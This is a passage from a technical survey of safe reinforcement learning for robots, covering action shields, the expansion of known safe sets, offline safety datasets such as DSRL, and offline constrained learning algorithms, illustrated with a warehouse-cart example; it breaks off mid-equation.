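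Another option is to reduce the computation at each step. ATACOM, a safety layer for robots, replaces the optimisation problem with a few matrix operations. It converts the policy's output into movement along the boundary of the permitted region, and shrinks any movement perpendicular to the boundary as the robot approaches it. The original version also shrinks movement away from the boundary, so a robot that gets close to a limit has trouble leaving. *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Magliano, Liu and colleagues, 2026) corrects this by checking the sign of each constraint's rate of change. If the proposed action would move the robot away from a constraint, the layer ignores that constraint.

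They tested the change on two simulated air hockey robots and a simulated quadrotor, with 15 training runs per experiment. The robots learned faster and generally performed better by the end of training. Violations stayed close to zero and were mostly no higher than without the change, except early in training. But the guarantee assumes a perfect model. Even in simulation, the faster air hockey arm caused small violations because the layer's model left out the motor torques and the low-level controller.

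### Shields built in simulation and tested on robots

Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026), in *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, transferred a shield from simulation to a real robot without retraining. Their system, FEARL, splits the policy into two networks. The large one interprets images and written instructions and passes a short summary to the small one, which also receives LiDAR (laser distance sensor) readings and chooses the action. The small network has only two layers of 32 units, so a verification program can analyse it before deployment and mark the regions of the input space where the network obeys the safety rules. The shield checks actions only outside those regions and replaces the unsafe ones.

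Under the five rules for indoor navigation, the robot may not drive forward if a LiDAR ray reads 20 centimetres or less. If the obstacle is to one side, the robot also may not turn towards that side. The rules don't include speed or stopping distance, which works because the simulated robot moves at no more than about 0.25 metres per second. The warehouse cart moves at 2 metres per second, so it would crash even if it followed these rules.

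In simulation, the shield removed all violations but lowered the success rate. Success fell from 73.1% to 71.3% with a custom controller, and from 80.1% to 68.2% with an off-the-shelf vision-language-action model, a large network that turns images and instructions into robot movements. The shield replaced only 1.13% of the off-the-shelf model's actions, so a few replacements at critical moments can apparently make many runs fail.

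Corsi and colleagues ran 18 episodes with the shield on the real robot, in an area of about 2.5 by 1.8 metres, and recorded no collisions. Without the shield, the collision rate was 27.8%, which would be 5 episodes in 18. The success rate was 61.1% in both cases, so the shield seems to have turned collisions into other kinds of failure. If both conditions had 18 episodes, a difference in collisions this large would arise by chance about 5% of the time. The result is encouraging, but it can't establish that collisions are rare, because zero collisions in 18 episodes is compatible with a true collision rate as high as 15%, at 95% confidence.

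For the physical robot, the verification covered only 77.1% of the possible inputs, and the method tolerates errors in up to 0.5% of the certified volume. The guarantee also relies on the LiDAR. Corsi and colleagues say it carries over as long as the safety sensors are properly calibrated. But the LiDAR scans only a flat slice covering the 180 degrees in front of the robot, so it could miss an overhanging shelf. When a ray has no valid reading, the software sets it to the maximum range of 3 metres, so a surface that returns no laser light looks like open space. The software also averages three to five scans, which delays the detection of an approaching obstacle by 0.1 to 0.2 seconds. The shield doesn't need the robot's position, however. When the position tracker failed in one trial, the robot lost its way but still avoided obstacles.

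A robot arm can drop a cup or knock over a neighbouring object without breaking any distance rule. Lou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SafeLoop*, trained a network to predict such hazards from camera images, joint positions and the proposed action. The network estimates how likely a hazard is and how soon it would occur, separately for the robot's body and for the objects. About once a second, a second, much smaller network decides whether to continue, save the current joint positions as a waypoint, or return the arm to an earlier waypoint. After a return, the original policy runs again, and because it samples its actions at random, the arm may take a different path.

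In simulation, with a policy called PI-0, the method reduced hazards from 1.21 to 0.22 per thousand steps and left success almost unchanged. Sampling a new action without moving the arm back reduced them only to 0.53. Lou and colleagues also tested the method on three physical tasks, folding cloth, stacking cups and putting a toy in a drawer, with 25 runs per task. Hazards fell by about 78% on average, and success did not change.

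SafeLoop's small decision network moved from the simulator to the real robot unchanged, but its hazard predictor needed further training on labelled real images. The method assumes that the cameras can see a hazard developing and that the hazard develops slowly enough for one decision per second to be sufficient. Lou and colleagues also state that a saved waypoint is not a formal certificate of safety. For example, returning the arm to an earlier position does not put back a cup that has already fallen.

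### Expanding a known safe set

A shield with a fixed permitted set can stay too cautious indefinitely, and it does nothing to direct learning. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) warns that safety filters can lead to arbitrarily bad exploration. Another approach starts from a small set of states known to be safe and uses new measurements to enlarge it.

Suppose the warehouse floor has ramps and the cart tips over where the floor tilts by more than 10 degrees. Tilt plays the part of the cost, and the cart can measure it only where it stands. It starts on a few flat squares that the engineer has already checked. To predict the tilt elsewhere, it uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model which assumes that nearby points have similar values and gives both a best estimate and a standard deviation for every unvisited point. After $n$ measurements, a square $s$ passes the safety test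 if

$$\mu_n(s)+\beta_n\,\sigma_n(s)\;\le\;10^\circ,$$

where $\mu_n$ is the estimate, $\sigma_n$ the standard deviation and $\beta_n$ the number of standard deviations added for caution. This is pessimism in its simplest form. If a square's estimated tilt is 5 degrees with a standard deviation of 3, it fails the test with $\beta_n=2$, because the upper bound is 11 degrees. A measurement on the next square that cuts the standard deviation to 2 lowers the bound to 9, and the square passes.

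A square that passes the test must also be reachable through other squares that pass, and the cart must be able to get back from it. If the cart can roll down a ramp but not climb it, visiting the level area at the bottom would end the exploration. Among the squares that meet these conditions, the cart visits one whose tilt is still uncertain, measures it, updates the model and repeats the test. The safe set then grows outwards from where it started.

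Sui and colleagues introduced the idea in 2015 with SafeOpt, an algorithm for tuning settings without trying a dangerous one. In 2016 Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause extended it to agents that move between states, for which the ability to return becomes important. These methods need a lot of prior knowledge. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) notes that SafeOpt assumes both a known safe starting point and a model of the constraint. The methods can also miss safe regions. If a strip of steep floor separates the cart from a level room, the cart will never enter the room, however useful it might be.

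### From safe states to safe policies

Listing safe states one by one is impossible for a robot with continuous sensor readings. ActSafe therefore works with policies. It learns a model of the dynamics and keeps the set $\mathcal{M}_n$ of all models that remain plausible after $n$ episodes. A policy's pessimistic cost is its expected cost under the worst of them:

$$P_n(\pi)=\max_{f\in\mathcal{M}_n} J_C(\pi,f).$$

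In the practical version, the agent may run a policy only if this worst case is within the cost limit. For example, if the limit is 25 and a policy would cost 10, 18 and 31 under the three models that remain plausible, the agent may not run it. If safer runs later rule out the third model, the agent may run the policy.

During the first phase, ActSafe ignores the task reward. Among the permitted policies, it runs the one whose trajectories pass through the states and actions where the model's predictions are most uncertain, since data from these runs rule out the most models. It switches to maximising reward later, because an agent that did so from the start might never collect the data needed to show that a better policy is safe.

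Yarden As and colleagues proved that, with high probability, every policy that ActSafe runs has an expected cost within the limit. The proof assumes smooth dynamics that a Gaussian process can represent, random noise of a known form, and at least one policy known to be safe at the start, which could come from a simulator. They also bounded the number of episodes needed to find a nearly optimal policy among those ActSafe can reach safely. This bound grows with at least the sixth power of the episode length, so doubling the length multiplies the bound by 64 or more.

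This theorem applies to every episode, but it limits only an average, so it doesn't generally rule out violations at individual steps. It does when the limit is zero, as in the pendulum experiment by As and colleagues, because costs can't be negative and an average of zero therefore excludes violations at any step, apart from events of probability zero. With a Gaussian process model, ActSafe incurred no cost while learning this task, whereas a version that relied on its best estimate of the dynamics did.

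For control from camera images, ActSafe replaces the Gaussian process with several neural networks and treats their disagreement as uncertainty, so the theorem no longer applies directly. The agent also starts by collecting data for 200,000 steps, during which violations don't count. In Safety Gym, it then violated the limit far less than earlier methods but sometimes earned less reward. To imitate a transfer from simulation to reality, As and colleagues trained the agent for 300,000 steps and then changed the motor gearing and floor damping. Pessimism helped the agent stay within the limit after the change, but both environments were simulated.

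Finding the worst of all plausible models is usually intractable, so ActSafe approximates it. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, draw a finite number of random models $f^1,\dots,f^M$ instead and require

$$J_C(\pi,f^m)\;\le\;\ell-\Delta\quad\text{for every } m=1,\dots,M.$$

With enough samples of the dynamics, one will probably be close to the real dynamics, and a policy that is safe under all the samples is safe under that one. The margin $\Delta$ allows for the remaining difference between that sample and the real dynamics. Exploration is also a constraint, so each policy must visit states uncertain enough to be informative. If the policy with the highest reward already does so, the agent can run it.

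The theory may require very many samples. If a random model has a probability of $e^{-10}$ of being close enough to reality, about 66,000 samples are needed for a 95% chance that at least one is. Vignola and colleagues found that 30 samples were enough in practice in their Gaussian process experiments and 5 were enough with neural networks, although the theorem does not cover the neural network version.

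They tested the neural version on a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind a barrier of tyres. A limit on the kinetic energy lost in collisions allowed only light contact. In three repetitions of 75 episodes, the car improved on its initial policy and stayed within the limit. A version that used only the average prediction of its networks lost more energy in collisions. An external motion capture system, which most warehouses don't have, tracked the car. The initial knowledge came from 25,000 real transitions, about seven minutes of driving at 60 decisions per second, recorded under a safe but mediocre policy. The paper suggests that a simulator could provide this knowledge instead, but this experiment did not test one.

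### What shielding does to recorded data

A shield changes the data as well as the behaviour. In the braking example, when the policy proposes to accelerate by 1 at a distance of one metre, the shield makes the cart brake by 2 instead. If the log stores only the proposed action, accelerating appears to slow the cart. That is accurate while the shield is in place, but a policy trained on this log could drive into the shelf if it runs without the shield.

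Storing only the executed action records the dynamics correctly but omits the action the policy proposed. Some learning algorithms need the probability that the policy would choose the recorded action, and they would give wrong results if the shield chose it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of training with a shield. An engineer can treat the shield as part of the environment, so that the agent learns from the actions it proposes, or build it into the policy, so that the executed action counts as the policy's own. A log that stores both the proposed and executed actions, and marks the steps where the shield intervened, supports either method.

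A policy that learns from its proposals may also come to depend on the shield. At one metre from the shelf, the shield turns every proposal above −2 into −2, so the cart gets the same reward whether the policy proposed coasting or accelerating hard. The reward therefore does not discourage reckless proposals. Adding a small penalty for the size of each correction discourages them.

The shield also leaves gaps in the data. With $\alpha=2$, a log of the shielded cart contains no transitions at full speed within a metre of a shelf. *Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration* (Yang, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem in online learning. As a policy becomes safer, it produces fewer violations to learn from, so its estimate of which states are feasible gets worse, which can make the policy less safe again.

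In a simulator, the engineer can fill these gaps by switching off the shield for some runs or placing the cart in dangerous states, then storing the resulting costs.

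## Turning simulated runs into an offline safety dataset

Building an offline dataset from a simulator requires choosing which policies to record, which of their runs to keep and what to store about each step. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023) developed a procedure for this in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, because the public datasets for offline learning at the time included rewards but no explicit safety constraints. Much of the later research uses or modifies their collection, DSRL (Datasets for Safe Reinforcement Learning).

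### Collecting varied runs

For most tasks, Liu and colleagues trained agents with several constrained algorithms, including CPO, FOCOPS and Lagrangian methods with PID control. They gradually raised or lowered the cost limit during training and recorded runs throughout. If the limit for the warehouse cart fell from 80 to 10, for example, the log would contain reckless, moderate and cautious driving. They wanted this variety, although it makes the log as a whole a bad thing to imitate. To increase the variety, they also kept some randomness in the policies' actions throughout training.

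They then pooled the runs for each task and drew each run as a point on a cost-reward plot, with total cost on the horizontal axis and total reward on the vertical axis. A run in which a cart makes many deliveries but keeps scraping shelves appears at the top right, and one in which it barely moves appears at the bottom left. The upper edge of the cloud of points shows the highest reward any run earned at each cost. In the Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks and the speed-limit tasks of Safety-Gymnasium, this edge generally rises to the right, so runs that incur more cost can also earn more reward.

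Many of the Safety-Gymnasium navigation tasks show no such slope. Their layouts are random, and a robot that starts with a clear path to the goal can earn a high reward with zero cost. A point at the top left may therefore reflect an easy layout rather than a careful policy. The trade-off reappears when Liu and colleagues average each policy's results over many runs.

The last step is a density filter, which removes runs from crowded parts of the plot. Suppose 900 of 1,000 cart runs end with no deliveries and no cost, while the other 100 are spread widely. A filter that keeps at most 20 runs from any small region would leave 120 runs and raise the share of varied ones from 10% to 83%. This gives a learning algorithm a more varied mix of runs to compare, but the share of dangerous runs in the dataset no longer shows how often the original policies were dangerous.

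### What a record contains

DSRL stores seven values for each step. The table shows example values for the cart, assuming a cost of 1 whenever it is less than half a metre from a shelf.

| Field | Example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | 0.55 m from shelf, 1.0 m/s | the state before the action |
| Action | brake at 2 m/s² | what the cart did |
| Next observation | 0.46 m from shelf, 0.8 m/s | the state a tenth of a second later |
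| Reward | 0 | no delivery at this step |
| Cost | 1 | the cart is now too close |
| Terminal | no | the task has not ended |
| Timeout | no | the run has not reached its maximum length |

The format copies D4RL, a widely used collection for ordinary offline learning, and adds the cost field. The last two fields are separate because a run stopped by its time limit, unlike one that ended on its own, might have incurred more cost if it had continued.

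Storing cost separately from reward lets an engineer change the limit later without collecting new data. The stored states sometimes let them add a new constraint too. *CORMA* (2026) uses the same data source for tasks with two or three constraints, such as a boundary, a maximum speed and a minimum speed. But the seven fields don't include the policy's probability of choosing the action, or the simulator's friction and masses. Anyone who will need these later has to store them when collecting the data.

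### The size of the collection

DSRL contains over 75,000 trajectories from 38 tasks.

| Source | Tasks | Trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| Safety-Gymnasium, navigation | 16 | 40,310 |
| Safety-Gymnasium, speed limits | 5 | 11,399 |
| Bullet-Safety-Gym | 8 | 14,498 |
| MetaDrive | 9 | 9,000 |

The paper's task-by-task list gives 15,384 trajectories for Bullet-Safety-Gym, 886 more than the smaller total. The list also gives 886 trajectories for a task in which a ball moves in a circle, so the smaller total probably omits that task.

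Each task has between 651 and 5,728 trajectories, and the maximum trajectory length ranges from 100 to 1,000 steps. If every trajectory reached its maximum length, the collection would hold about 64 million transitions.

The MetaDrive data came instead from a rule-based driver, the Intelligent Driver Model, and Liu and colleagues varied how aggressively it drove. The cost in these tasks covers speeding, collisions and leaving the road. An algorithm that does well on them has therefore learned from a fairly narrow range of drivers, none of them constrained agents.

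### Safe at which limit?

None of the seven fields marks a run as safe, because whether a run is safe depends on the cost limit. The next table lists ten hypothetical runs of the cart in order of cost and shows which ones a filter would keep at limits of 10 and 20.

| Run | Deliveries | Cost | Limit of 10 | Limit of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | keep | keep |
| B | 3 | 4 | keep | keep |
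| C | 5 | 8 | keep | keep |
| D | 4 | 12 | remove | keep |
| E | 7 | 15 | remove | keep |
| F | 8 | 19 | remove | keep |
| G | 9 | 26 | remove | remove |
| H | 10 | 33 | remove | remove |
| I | 12 | 45 | remove | remove |
| J | 13 | 70 | remove | remove |

At a limit of 10, the safe data consists of three runs with an average of 3.3 deliveries. Raising the limit to 20 adds runs D, E and F, which brings the total to six runs and the average to 4.8. Because the limit determines which runs count as safe, Liu and colleagues test each algorithm at three limits, using 20, 40 and 80 for Safety-Gymnasium and 10, 20 and 40 for the other simulators.

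Filtering run by run is also stricter than the usual constraint, which limits only the average cost. Runs A to I have an average cost of 18, so a policy that copied all nine equally often would meet a limit of 20. It would make 6.7 deliveries per run, compared with 4.8 for a policy that copied only runs A to F. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026), which uses DSRL for its tests, points out that the benchmark's safety criterion is such an average.

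Some researchers label runs relative to each other instead. *SafeMIL* (2025) uses the higher-reward runs in DSRL, taking preferred runs from the quarter with the lowest costs and non-preferred runs from the quarter with the highest. Average costs across its six tasks range from about 10 to 16 for the preferred groups and from 88 to 325 for the non-preferred groups. At a cost limit of 10, the average preferred run would still be unsafe on five of the six tasks.

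### Damaging the data on purpose

Data from a real warehouse would have faults that a carefully collected benchmark lacks. Liu and colleagues provide three filters that imitate these faults. A filter always produces the same dataset when given the same settings, so different teams can compare results.

One filter varies the density of the data. Keeping every second run in the table, for example, would imitate a company with only half as many hours of recordings. Most of the algorithms tested on DSRL incurred lower safety costs when they had more data.

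Another filter removes a chosen region of the cost-reward plot, as if the data had been collected with only reckless or only timid policies. Without runs C, E and F, the cart's data would contain slow, safe runs with two to four deliveries and dangerous ones with nine to thirteen, but no runs that were both safe and productive. Liu and colleagues call such data tempting, because it makes danger look like the only way to earn a high reward. Removing the high-reward runs from the high-cost side produces a low-reward dataset, which tends to make the learned policies safer but less useful.

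The remaining filter adds misleading outliers. It takes a small share of the high-cost runs, up to 10% in the experiments, and relabels them with low cost and high reward. A failed bumper sensor could cause a similar fault in the warehouse. If the log showed a cost of 5 instead of 70 for run J, the most dangerous run would pass both limits and become the most attractive example in the dataset. Checking the recorded costs wouldn't reveal the error, because the records would be wrong.

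### Why unsafe runs stay in the data

An algorithm that imitates everything in DSRL usually exceeds the limit, so deleting the unsafe runs is often sensible for pure imitation. But algorithms that estimate the future cost of each action need the unsafe runs too. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Supervision* (2025) lists demonstrations of deliberate constraint violations among the data a safe learner needs.

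The data can also fail to show that a violation has become unavoidable. Suppose a supervisor takes over, and the recording stops, whenever the cart gets dangerously close to a shelf. The log may then end with the cart 60 centimetres from the shelf and moving towards it at 2 metres per second, with a cost of 0 at every step. Even at its hardest braking, the cart needs about 33 centimetres to stop, so it can't avoid coming within half a metre of the shelf. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) calls such states safe but infeasible.

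To measure the effect, they removed all the unsafe data from 17 DSRL tasks and trained three strong offline algorithms on the remaining safe data. They counted a policy as safe if its average cost was at most 10. One algorithm produced safe policies on only two of the tasks, another on one, and the third on none.

Xue and colleagues then generated the missing violations. A large language model turns a written description of the danger into a cost function that is stricter than the real rule, so that states near a violation also count as unsafe. The function must flag every one of 100 recorded unsafe transitions without flagging too much of the safe data. Neural networks learn the dynamics from the safe data, then predict short continuations from recorded states, with noise added to the actions. The method keeps the continuations that contain a violation.

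With this addition, the same three algorithms were safe on 8, 12 and 15 of the 17 tasks. But each algorithm's average normalised reward fell by at least half, and the safest one's fell from 0.50 to 0.14. The method also needs the 100 real violations for its check, and its dynamics model has to make predictions where it has little or no data. On the navigation tasks, where the dynamics are harder to learn, longer predictions made the policies less safe.

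How many unsafe examples a dataset should contain depends on its purpose. *Bresa* (2025) trains a network to predict risk using 50,000 transitions from a maze, of which 6,034 (12%) are violations. The records omit the reward, which the network doesn't need. In the simulated robot-arm dataset from *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026), 88.6% of trajectories contain at least one violation. This figure isn't comparable to the 12%, because a single violation makes a whole trajectory count as unsafe. Both datasets would be very bad for imitation learning, but neither is meant for it.

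*ManiGuard* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps only runs that are both successful and safe. The released dataset has 8,000 simulated demonstrations of a robot arm doing household tasks, 40 for each of 200 tasks, made by a motion-planning program or a human operator. A monitor checks every step against formal rules, including rules about the order of events. After training on these demonstrations, the robot engaged with the task and stayed safe in 51–72% of runs, up from 16–40%, depending on the policy. But the trained policies still broke a rule in 21–42% of the runs in which they engaged with the task, and adding more demonstrations of the same kind didn't eliminate the violations. That fits the argument for storing violations, but Peng and colleagues didn't test whether unsafe examples would have helped.

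### Creating faults in good runs

Waiting for a policy to make useful mistakes can be slow, so some researchers add them deliberately. In *SafeCasa*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) started from safe human demonstrations in a simulated kitchen, then made the gripper open too early or hold an object badly, or put an obstacle in the arm's path. Human operators added other cases, including collisions between the gripper and its target, and failures in which nothing unsafe happened. The main dataset's 1,115 trajectories cover all four combinations of success or failure with safe or unsafe behaviour. Each trajectory is labelled with the type of hazard and, where there is one, the moment it begins.

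Each run needs separate labels for success and safety because a dropped object can still land in the right place. Using every successful run as a good example would teach a robot that dropping objects is acceptable.

Inserted faults may not look like the mistakes that policies make on their own. Kim and colleagues tested this with 249 runs of a trained robot policy, all kept out of the training data. They trained two vision-language models to recognise unsafe runs and scored them by F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of unsafe runs detected. One model improved from 60 to 75 on held-out runs like those in its training data, but only from 51 to 55 on the policy's runs. The other identified no unsafe runs before training, and scored 68 and 57 afterwards. These scores may overstate how well the models would work in practice, because the test images of unsafe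 runs were centred on the moment when the fault began.

### Reshaping a dataset towards a chosen cost

If a dataset contains few runs with the desired balance of cost and reward, a learning algorithm can sample them more often. This fails when the dataset has no such runs, as in the tempting version of the cart's data. *OASIS* (Yao, Cen and colleagues, 2024) trains a diffusion model to generate such runs. A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into realistic data by removing a little of the noise at a time. Here, the output is a short sequence of states.

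The user chooses a target $y$, consisting of a cost and a reward. The model takes a real state from the dataset as the start of the sequence and fills the rest with noise. At each step $k$, a neural network estimates the noise in the sequence $x_k$ twice, once with the target and once without it, and combines the results:

$$\hat\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(x_k,\varnothing,k)+w\,\bigl[\epsilon_\theta(x_k,y,k)-\epsilon_\theta(x_k,\varnothing,k)\bigr].$$

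Here $\varnothing$ means "no target", and a larger weight $w$ pushes the sequence harder towards the chosen cost and reward. Once the noise is gone, another network infers which action would lead from each state to the next, and two more predict the reward and cost of each step. The output has the same form as recorded data, so an ordinary offline algorithm can train on it.

Yao and colleagues tested this on tempting versions of six Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks with a cost limit of 20. The algorithm they used exceeded the limit on all six tasks when trained on the original data but on none when trained on the generated data. Training on the generated data also lowered its reward on every task, slightly on some but from 0.76 to 0.13 for a drone flying down a corridor. On one task, a generated dataset less than 2% the size of the original was enough to learn a good policy.

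The costs of these generated sequences are predictions, since no simulator ran them. The model could join the fast start of one cart run to the careful end of another with braking that no real cart could manage. The paper proves a bound on how far the final policy can exceed the limit, but with a discount factor of 0.99 and a maximum cost of 1 per step, the bound multiplies the method's combined errors by 200, so a combined error of 0.05 would allow an excess of 10. If a simulator is available, replaying the generated actions in it would replace the predicted states and costs with simulated ones.

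### Selecting safe runs without a cost for every step

Data from outside a simulator often has no cost field. Haroon and Fleming (2026), in *Certified Safety Curation*, tried to select safe runs from DSRL without using its cost field. Someone compares pairs of short clips and says which looks safer. A network learns from these answers to score individual states. The method then ranks runs by their average score, and the engineer keeps those above a threshold.

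To set the threshold, the method draws 200 runs at random and checks only whether each exceeded the cost limit. Suppose 30 of them score above the strictest threshold. The method aims to certify that at most 25% of all runs above that threshold are unsafe, with at most a 10% chance of issuing a false certificate. It can do so if no more than 4 of the 30 are unsafe. With 5 or more, it returns a selection marked as uncertified. If the strictest threshold passes, the method tries looser ones until one fails.

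The method issued certificates on 4 of 15 DSRL tasks. A certificate applies only to the selected data, not to a policy trained on it. The benchmark's cost function supplied all the answers, so the experiments don't show how human mistakes would affect the method.

Haroon and Fleming also found that imitating complete safe runs gave safe policies on 12 of the 15 tasks, while imitating only the safe clips from all runs gave safe policies on 2. Their explanation is that avoiding a hazard takes many steps, and cutting a run into clips breaks up the manoeuvre.

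### How much comes from real systems

None of DSRL's 38 tasks uses data from a physical system, and Liu and colleagues ask other researchers to contribute some. The later household datasets still rely mostly on simulation. SafeCasa's human operators controlled a simulated robot, and ManiGuard's 8,000 demonstrations are simulated, although it uses a physical arm to test policies.

*Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) is an exception because it uses about two years of tracking data from real vessels in the Singapore Strait. The tracks had no rewards or costs, so the researchers added a reward for reaching the destination and a cost for coming within 555 metres of another vessel. In the congested situations they chose for testing, the expert captains came that close 30% of the time. Real expert data can therefore contain many violations of a rule added afterwards. The researchers still tested the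 learned policy in simulation, with the other ships following their recorded paths.

Collecting data on a real robot is slower than in simulation. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) collected 180,000 transitions from a legged robot that walked autonomously for about an hour. At that rate, matching the roughly 64 million transitions in DSRL would take about 350 hours. Before each movement, the software predicted where the robot would end up and chose another command if that point was outside a safe rectangle. If several attempts produced no acceptable command, it sent the robot back towards the centre. Like a shield, these precautions protect the robot but leave gaps in the data.

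## Learning a safe policy from a fixed dataset

Gaps in a dataset matter because an offline algorithm can't try an action to see what happens. Suppose the warehouse cart's log shows it braking and coasting one metre from a shelf, but never swerving there at full speed. A neural network trained on the log still estimates a cost for the swerve, but the estimate may be far off because the log has no outcome to correct it.

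### Why the errors make policies unsafe

Many algorithms learn a value $Q_C(s,a)$, the expected future cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following the policy. For each recorded transition, they move this value towards

$$c+\gamma_c\,Q_C(s',a'),$$

where $c$ is the recorded cost, $s'$ is the recorded next state and $a'$ is the action the policy would choose there. The dataset may contain no example of $a'$. If the policy picks the action with the lowest estimated cost, it will tend to pick one whose cost the network underestimates. Take five actions that would each lead to a cost of 10, with estimates of 6, 9, 10, 11 and 14. The errors average zero, but the policy picks the 6, and the update passes this error back to the state before. An online agent would take the action, incur a cost of about 10 and correct its estimate. Reward estimates have the opposite bias, because the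 policy picks actions whose reward the network overestimates.

A cost limit makes these errors more serious. As Liu and colleagues point out, small errors rarely matter in ordinary offline learning. If every estimate is too high by the same amount, the best action still looks best. With a limit, however, the algorithm compares the estimate with a fixed number. Suppose the limit is 20. If the cart's policy costs 26 but the estimate is 18, the algorithm doesn't penalise cost and makes the policy more reckless. If another policy costs 14 but the estimate is 24, the algorithm keeps raising the penalty until the cart barely moves.

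Lagrangian training in a simulator corrects such mistakes because it measures the cost of fresh runs in every round. Offline training can adjust the multiplier using only the estimated cost.

### Four early approaches

The simplest remedy is to avoid estimating future cost. BC-Safe deletes every run whose cost exceeds the limit, then trains a network to imitate the remaining runs by making the recorded actions as probable as possible. A limit of 20 leaves runs A to F of the ten cart runs in the previous section. BC-Safe gives the run with two deliveries as much influence as the one with eight. It also needs enough safe runs and must be retrained whenever the limit changes.

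Penalised value learning is meant to improve on the recorded behaviour. In BCQ-Lag, a generative model trained on the data generates actions that are typical for the current state, and another network adjusts them slightly, which keeps the policy close to the data. The algorithm then selects actions with a high estimated reward minus $\lambda$ times the estimated cost. However, the multiplier $\lambda$ itself still depends on the estimated cost.

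Constraints-penalised Q-learning (CPQ) raises the estimated cost of actions unlike those in the data, so that they look unsafe. Its reward values then ignore any future that begins with an unsafe-looking action:

$$Q(s,a)\;\leftarrow\; r+\gamma\,\mathbf{1}\bigl[Q_C(s',a')\le\ell\bigr]\,Q(s',a').$$

The bracketed term is 1 if the next action appears to meet the limit and 0 otherwise. If the cost estimates are too high nearly everywhere, future reward drops out of the calculation and nothing in it favors moving the cart. If the estimates are too low, the term doesn't exclude any actions.

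COptiDICE uses distribution correction. It gives each recorded state and action a weight $w(s,a)$, which is how often the new policy would visit that pair divided by how often the dataset does. With one discount factor $\gamma$ for both reward and cost, the problem becomes

$$\max_{w}\;\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal D}[w\,r]-\alpha\,D(w)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal D}[w\,c]\le(1-\gamma)\,\ell,$$

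where $\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal D}$ is an average over the dataset and $D(w)$ grows as the weights move away from 1. Another condition ensures that the weighted visits are consistent with the dynamics. The algorithm then imitates the weighted data.

Copying whole runs illustrates what reweighting can achieve. If the cart copied run F 96% of the time and run I the other 4%, it would average 8.2 deliveries at a cost of 20. But the penalty $D(w)$ discourages such a policy because it would rely almost entirely on run F, which may have been lucky. The algorithm can still misjudge the cost because it has to estimate the weights.

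The constrained decision transformer (CDT) is a sequence model, a network that predicts the next item in a series. For each recorded step, the software calculates how much reward and cost were still to come in that run. The network learns to predict the recorded action from these two totals and the recent states and actions. The same trained model can be used with any cost limit, so an engineer can request, for example, eight deliveries at a cost of 19. As the cart drives, the software subtracts the reward and cost received so far from these targets.

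However, no run in the cart's data matches a request for 13 deliveries at a cost of 5. Koirala, Jiang and colleagues (2024) note in *Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* that CDT often can't meet both targets at once, which makes the targets hard to choose. A run's low cost can also be due to luck. If the low-cost runs happened to have easy layouts, requesting a low cost won't make the next layout easy.

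### The 2023 comparison

Liu and colleagues compared these methods on their DSRL datasets in 2023. For each task they used three cost limits and three random seeds, and tested every policy in 20 runs. They scaled reward so that 0 is the lowest total recorded for the task and 1 is the highest. The table gives averages over the 15 Safety-Gymnasium tasks in their main results. BC-All imitates every run in the dataset, safe or not.

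| Method | Reward | Normalised cost |
|---|---|---|
| BC-All | 0.34 | 2.30 |
| BC-Safe | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| BCQ-Lag | 0.41 | 2.88 |
| CPQ | 0.36 | 3.15 |
| COptiDICE | 0.23 | 1.54 |
| CDT | 0.48 | 1.01 |

Only BC-Safe stayed within the limit on average, though it exceeded the limit on two tasks. CDT exceeded it by just 1% on average, but did so on nine tasks.

CPQ's results fit the argument about biased estimates. On a task in which a car presses buttons, its cost was 12.5 times the limit. But on the three driving tasks in the same results, it incurred almost no cost and earned less reward than the worst recorded run.

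The scores also average over the three limits, which can hide failures at the strictest one. With the Safety-Gymnasium limits of 20, 40 and 80, a policy with a cost of 34 under every limit has normalised costs of 1.7, 0.85 and 0.43. These average 0.99, so the policy counts as safe.

When Liu and colleagues reduced the amount of data, the costs of BCQ-Lag and CPQ changed noticeably, while CDT still performed well. Adding outliers (dangerous runs relabelled as low-cost and high-reward) sharply raised CPQ's cost and lowered its reward on the Safety-Gymnasium tasks.

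### Learning which runs to avoid

BC-Safe discards the unsafe runs, though a policy could learn from them what not to do. *Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trajectory Classification* (Gong, Kumar and Varakantham, 2025) uses them as negative examples in a method called TraC. TraC first sorts the runs into a desirable group, made up of the safe runs with the highest rewards, and an undesirable group, made up of all unsafe runs and, on some tasks, the safe runs with the lowest rewards. If the limit is 20 and the top half of the safe runs count as desirable, the cart's desirable runs would be C, E and F. Runs G to J would be undesirable, and A, B and D would either join them or be left out of both groups.

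TraC then trains a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ to imitate the whole dataset, and scores each run by how much more probable the new policy makes its actions:

$$\psi(\tau)=\sum_t \gamma^t\,\alpha\,\log\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}.$$

A sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns the score into a probability that the run is desirable. If the new policy makes each of ten actions twice as probable as the reference policy does, with $\alpha=0.2$ and no discounting, the score is 1.39 and the probability is 0.8. Training minimises

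$$-\mathbb{E}\bigl[\lambda_d\,w_\tau\,y\,\log\sigma(\psi(\tau))+\lambda_u\,w_\tau\,(1-y)\,\log(1-\sigma(\psi(\tau)))\bigr],$$

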